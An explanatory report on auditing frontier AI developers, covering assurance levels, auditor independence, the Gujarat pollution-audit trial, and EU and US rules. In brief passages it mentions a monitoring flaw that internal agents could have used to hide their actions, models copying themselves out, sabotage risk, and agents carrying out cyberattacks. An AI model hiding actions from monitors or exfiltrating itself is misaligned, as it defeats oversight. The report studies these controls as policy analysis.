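Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if developers and funders invested heavily soon.

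At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them, and the paper acknowledges that some other industries would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For example, they would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

At the higher levels, auditors also have to establish that the company has not hidden a model from them. One method is compute accounting, in which they compare the company's total computing capacity with records of its use. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI processors and can explain 97% of their use over a year. The unexplained 3% equals 36,000 processors running for a month, which might be enough to train a substantial model in secret.

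### What auditors can borrow and what they have to build

Brundage and colleagues base much of the structure of their proposed AI audits on financial auditing. A company prepares its accounts and an outsider checks them, and they suggest treating the safety report published with a model in the same way. They also borrow the distinction between error and fraud. An auditor looking for errors can work from samples that the company provides, but one looking for fraud has to consider whether the company selectively chose or altered them.

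The paper builds on ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which are established ways of checking ordinary security. It borrows from information security certification the principle that an organisation must maintain its controls after the audit. For AI, it proposes that an audit's conclusion should lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. It also recommends that the lead auditor see the findings of conventional security assessors, since two teams working separately could each assume that the other had checked the model weights.

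There is no agreement on how large a change to a model should invalidate an audit. When Brundage and colleagues published their paper, secure enclaves had been tried only on small systems. They propose creating an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their credentials. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, so a sudden requirement for thorough audits would probably produce many superficial ones.

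### The argument for audits

The case for relying on audits has three premises:

1. Outsiders cannot check companies' claims themselves.
2. An auditor with enough access can check them.
3. The auditor will report the findings truthfully.

An audit's value depends on the auditor's access and honesty. Suppose that 30% of companies' security claims are false, and that an auditor detects 80% of the false ones and never faults a true one. If the auditor reports everything, a claim that passes has about an 8% chance of being false. If the auditor hides half of the false claims it detects, the chance is about 20%. If the auditor detects nothing or hides everything, the chance remains 30%, the same as without an audit.

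### Could published reports be enough?

Companies already publish safety policies and test results, and anybody can test a model that is on sale. Self-declaration works reasonably well for many consumer products. Manufacturers that sell in the European Union can often declare that their own products meet safety rules, but they have to keep test records, authorities make spot checks, and a false declaration has legal consequences. Similar rules might be enough for claims about AI that outsiders can test, such as whether a model refuses certain requests.

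Public reports would be less useful for claims about the security of model weights, because a company that described its defences in enough detail for the public to check them would also help thieves. The public also cannot see what a company leaves out of its reports, although employees can sometimes reveal it if the law protects them from retaliation.

Aviation shows the danger of letting a company check its own work. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of the Boeing employees who certified parts on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure from management. These employees had all the access they needed, so the problem was their lack of independence.

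### The lack of agreed criteria for safety

An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests its policy required before releasing a model, but judging whether the model was safe enough to release requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted set of criteria is detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. They also point out that verifying a trivial claim, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system", has little value.

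If auditors measure each company only against its own policy, a company with a vague policy will pass more easily than one with a demanding policy. Detailed common criteria would reduce this problem, but companies could then aim to satisfy them without reducing the risk. The paper proposes combining standard criteria with freedom for auditors to choose tests and follow up unexpected findings.

The science of testing also limits what audits can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test setting. Even an auditor with perfect access would face this difficulty.

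These objections weaken the case for broad verdicts such as "this company is safe", but auditors can still check narrower claims, such as who can read the weights or whether executives followed the company's release procedure. Security claims are generally easier to audit than claims about a model's behaviour because detailed lists of controls already exist.

### Every SL3 control present, but no attack

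Suppose an auditor examines a laboratory against RAND's list of 262 controls for SL3, the level meant to stop organised crime and insiders. The auditor confirms that every control is present, but nobody has tried to break in. (If the list itself requires a penetration test, the auditor cannot mark that control as present until somebody has carried one out.)

The auditor can support a lab's claim that it had all 262 controls in place on particular systems on particular dates, but the claim that a criminal syndicate would probably fail to steal the lab's weights needs more evidence. If each control independently had a 99% chance of working as intended, the chance that all 262 did would be about 7% (0.99²⁶²). Most single faults would not expose the weights, but an attacker might combine several, and an auditor who checks the controls separately could miss the combination.

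An attack by skilled testers would provide better evidence, although even several failed attacks leave much uncertainty. If three independent teams with a syndicate's skills all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. After ten failures, the upper limit is 26%.

The auditor should therefore report, as two separate findings, that the controls are present and that no attack test was done. A customer who read only that the laboratory "passed an SL3 audit" would probably assume that somebody had tested the defences.

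### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Before its collapse, the energy company Enron was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, an existing business partner, for embedded evaluation, and that it is also discussing pilot projects with non-profits that would use their own money.

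Refusing payment removes only one source of pressure on an auditor. A non-profit that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to evaluate the next model, and may soften its findings to keep that access. Unless a law requires an audit, the developer also decides whether one happens.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that audit firms disclose their other ties, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%. If there were a dozen developers and each hired one auditor, only one firm could meet that limit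 by auditing developers alone. Other firms would also need clients that aren't frontier developers, or the limit would have to be higher.

Developers may make independent auditing harder. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), citing Reuters, says the measures under consideration include barring auditors from working for rival laboratories at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but if it applied to whole firms and not just individual staff, it would make each auditor more dependent on one developer. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, wide access and protection from retaliation.

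### A trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from industrial pollution in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants in the state of Gujarat, where a court had required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors every year. As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for false reports.

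The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants in the ordinary system reported paying.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
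- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. The new incentives therefore changed the auditors' behaviour and did not simply attract more honest auditors.

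The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much the readings normally vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from accurate reports.

The trial is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect their honesty. It also suggests that certification, rotation and the threat of punishment may not be enough when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

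AI audits differ from Gujarat's pollution audits in several important ways. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading and get a comparable number, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether a model is safe. Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because 42 audit firms were working there in the trial's first year. Few organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, and fewer have the right specialists for a particular audit. Gujarat's auditors also competed on price, often charging less than honest measurements would cost. AI evaluators that depend on their reputation and take no fees have different incentives, so the 29% figure can't be used to estimate how often they mislead the public.

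The effect of an audit also depends on the regulator's power. Gujarat's pollution board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, while a developer that fails a voluntary audit may face no penalty. Honest AI audits might therefore better inform the public but change companies' behaviour less than honest audits did in Gujarat.

Repeat checks are probably the easiest part to copy. If a dozen developers had annual audits, a second team repeating 20% of them would do two or three a year. This would cost $2 million to $3 million a year at the paper's minimum estimate of $1 million for an AAL-2 audit. The second team could focus on facts that both teams should be able to establish, such as how many people have access to the weights. Random assignment would help non-profits more than central payment would, because it would stop a developer from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time.

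### Completed reviews of developers

By late 2026, outsiders had completed several reviews that had some features of an audit. In one, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including the company's methods and evidence. METR saw an unredacted version of the report, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, although three of them work for METR.

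OpenAI asked outside reviewers to critique its risk assessment for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. They read unpublished drafts, which focused on whether further training could give the model dangerous abilities, and recommended changes. They reviewed the company's reasoning about one model and did not audit the company as a whole.

METR's report on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI looked beyond individual products. METR stated that the companies had removed no information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers could not see the removed material, but they had an outside organization's assurance about how much it mattered.

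The closest thing to a security review was a pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, in which one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its internal agents (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the devices they used stayed on the premises.

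In this small pilot, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards. METR and Redwood had not returned to verify the fixes, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators, unlike in some earlier projects, could not independently disclose what the company had removed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

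According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information, but the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. A company may need to remove details that would help an attacker, but changing the tone and emphasis is harder to justify because readers rely on them to judge how serious the findings are.

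## Laws, contracts and agreements that refer to the standards

A court had ordered the plants in Gujarat to hire auditors. Most NIST and ISO/IEC standards have no such order behind them, but a law, a regulator, a buyer, a court or a company's own promise can give them force.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A law, or a rule made under it, can make a standard compulsory by naming it, as happened with SP 800-53 for US federal agencies. The drafters must specify which edition applies. US federal regulations can incorporate only the edition that the government approved for that rule, so a regulation may keep requiring an outdated version until somebody amends it. A law that refers to whatever edition is current avoids this problem, but it lets a standards committee change legal duties without a vote in the legislature.

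A regulator can also treat a company that meets a standard as having met the legal duties the standard covers, without separate proof. The European Union calls this a presumption of conformity and grants it only for "harmonised" standards. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no such presumption unless the European bodies adopt that standard and the Commission lists it.

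Buyers can write a standard into their contracts. A clause in US defence contracts requires companies that hold certain defence information to apply SP 800-171. A company can avoid this requirement by declining the work.

In a negligence case, a court must decide whether a company took reasonable care, and a widely used standard is convenient evidence. A 2018 Ohio law lets a company sued over a breach of personal information defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to SP 800-53, the ISO/IEC 27000 family or one of several other frameworks. The defence covers only breaches of personal information, so it would not help a developer sued over stolen model weights.

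Finally, a company can bind itself by making a promise. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, brought a case against TRUSTe over a broken promise of yearly checks. A developer that advertised SL3 protection without having it could face a similar complaint.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly the most capable ones, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". In July 2025 the Commission published a more detailed, voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

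The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires each company to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The list does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them. An earlier draft would have required every company to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version lets a company set a lower goal if it expects less capable attackers, although the Commission can challenge that goal.

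The code is firmer about safeguards. An appendix lists measures such as a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored, and a company may replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, picks out four requirements on insiders:

- background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights
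- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
- checks for tampering with training data

The third treats the model itself as a possible insider. The code also requires regular security reviews by outsiders. It calls for outside evaluations of models, with exceptions, such as when a company started looking early enough but found no qualified evaluator.

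OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company that has not signed can show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity. Companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the Commission can still examine whether they followed it.

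The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order its recall. Information requests may matter most for security, because the Commission can ask for a company's Security Goal and for evidence that its defences meet that goal. A company that breaks the rules, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

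### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by explaining that it uses ISO/IEC 27001, SP 800-53, RAND's levels or a mixture. The law does not set a minimum level of security.

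SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer follows its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers some reason to promise less. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A spy could therefore steal a model and use it for years without triggering the duty to report.

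In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from January 1, 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, applicants must submit a written procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

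That last rule will need interpretation. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405 may not cover that kind of investigation, but auditors of frontier models will often need expensive access that only the developer can supply.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organization", for auditors that demonstrate their expertise to the state. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The legal protection a developer gains by hiring one weakened while SB 813 was before the legislature. In April 2025, California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described a bill that gave developers immunity from civil claims if a state-approved private body had certified the model. By May, according to California Senate Appropriations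 Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification created only a presumption of reasonable care, which the other side could rebut. Under the final law, an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a lawsuit.

Suppose criminals use a model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer, which had passed an audit. The first version of the bill would have ended the case. Under the second, the hospital would have had to produce evidence that the developer was careless. Under the law as passed, the court weighs the audit along with the other evidence, including what the audit left out. The final version gives a developer less reason to pay for an audit but also less to gain from a lenient one.

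BSA, which represents software companies, opposed the bill as premature and said it did too little to ensure that the verifiers were competent. The second objection is serious, because few people have audited frontier developers. Later in September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to publish its criteria for the verifiers by May 1, 2027, which leaves less time to define competence.

Newsom also asked four experts how to strengthen the laws and published their recommendations on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state's standards would refer to national and international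 ones. Officials might assign evaluations to auditors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. None of this is law, and legislators could not introduce bills until December 7.

CalMatters also reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI that week over cyberattacks by its agents. The case could give an early indication of what care a court expects a developer to take, and whether the October guidance on control incidents influences that expectation.

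New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and follows SB 53 closely. Both laws let the company choose its security standard, but the RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most reports in California. Illinois SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028, which California's laws do not.

### Defence contracts and the White House accord

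Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering insider and supply-chain risks, tampering and theft. The framework must draw on existing references, including NIST's SP 800 series, and build on schemes such as the department's certification programme for contractors. It could close part of the gap left by SP 800-171, which does not normally cover a contractor's own model weights. Contractors will have to comply only once the department puts the framework into its contracts, and it will not bind developers that sell nothing to the department.

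Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord of September 29, 2026, in which each company promises four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

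Each company decides what it intends its controls to do, so an auditor could report that weak controls are operating as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices". The four layers cover dangerous capabilities and models that break into other systems, but do not mention the theft of a model. The signatories accept that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

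The instruments differ most in whose standard they use:

| Instrument | Security | Testing and audit | Whose standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Company names the attackers it will stop and applies listed measures or equivalents | Outside security reviews, and outside evaluations with exceptions | The code's own |
| California SB 53 | Company publishes how it protects unreleased weights | Company publishes how it uses outside assessors | Company's choice, with an explanation of how it uses national and international standards |
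| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty on developers | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | Auditors' procedures refer to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Company's choice |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Framework for contractors, covering theft, tampering and insiders | Depends on the framework | Must draw on NIST's SP 800 series |
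| White House accord | Controls on what models do | Outside auditor or evaluator | None yet, to be agreed by the companies |

None of the instruments in the table requires a developer to apply a particular NIST or ISO/IEC standard to the weights of a model that it sells only to private customers.

### RAND's comparison with other industries

Other industries have had longer to find out what makes security rules work. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, compared US rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors. They found four elements in every scheme, and concluded that a scheme works less well when any of them is weak. The table compares RAND's view of AI in 2025 with the position in late 2026:

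| Element | A failure in another industry | Frontier AI in 2025, according to RAND | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Too few investigators for health records | Several agencies and industry groups could take the lead, given more resources | The EU and some states have authority, but no US federal regulator does |
| Security requirements | Cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants left unrevised for more than a decade | A patchwork, with standards still in development | More detailed lists, mostly drafts or voluntary |
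| Verification | Defence contractors wrongly declared that they complied | Some voluntary audits and outside tests | First embedded evaluators, and California's register of auditors due in 2027 |
| Enforcement | Some electricity companies ignored voluntary rules | Hard to find effective penalties in a largely unregulated industry | Fines possible in the EU and California |

Legislatures can easily overlook enforcement capacity when they pass a law. The health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and the office that enforces them was at one point down to 60 investigators, or one for about every 17,000 organisations. Enforcement would take fewer people for frontier AI, because a small team could get to know a dozen developers well. But the team would need specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

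The evidence on verification is the most useful for AI. The Defense Department once let contractors declare their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found missing multi-factor authentication and poor protection for sensitive information. The department has since required many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Early audits of health organisations also found widespread failures that self-assessment had missed. Outside checks can fail too. Researchers who tested the scanning services used to certify payment systems found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

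Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on breaches to say which scheme produces the best security. They also interviewed few current employees of AI laboratories. Their comparison is better evidence about what makes companies follow rules than about whether the rules stop attackers.

### The case for and against mandates

For years an industry body ran voluntary rules for the electricity grid, and some companies did not fully follow them. The body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. AI developers are under similar pressure to spend no more on security than their rivals do. A mandate would let a company invest in security without falling behind rivals that would otherwise spend less.

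Opponents of mandates argue that fixed rules can become badly outdated. Besides the unrevised guidance, the whole chemical programme lost its legal authority in 2023, when its statute expired. Rules for AI could become outdated much faster. RAND outlines a scheme whose strictest tier covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 53. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, two years later a developer could match a model at that threshold with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and the new model would fall into a lower tier. California has at least planned for this by requiring a state department to review SB 53's definitions every year.

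Detailed rules can also encourage box-ticking. One security expert told RAND that companies may complete the prescribed steps and assume they are secure. But a security manager who worked under the strict rules for classified information liked them because they left little doubt about what to do. Flexible rules suit companies that differ widely, but somebody competent has to judge each company's plan. Both kinds of rule burden small firms, some of which have given up defence work because of the cost. That burden is less of a concern for a law that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although the threshold also exempts a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

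RAND's sketch of a mandatory scheme combines the two approaches. Every covered developer would apply a fixed set of basic controls, and those with the most powerful models would also have to achieve stated results, such as keeping state hackers from accessing the weights. Government teams would test the defenses by attacking them. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. If the company gained more than that by delaying repairs, a fine alone would not persuade it to make them, so the regulator could also halt training or deployment until it did.
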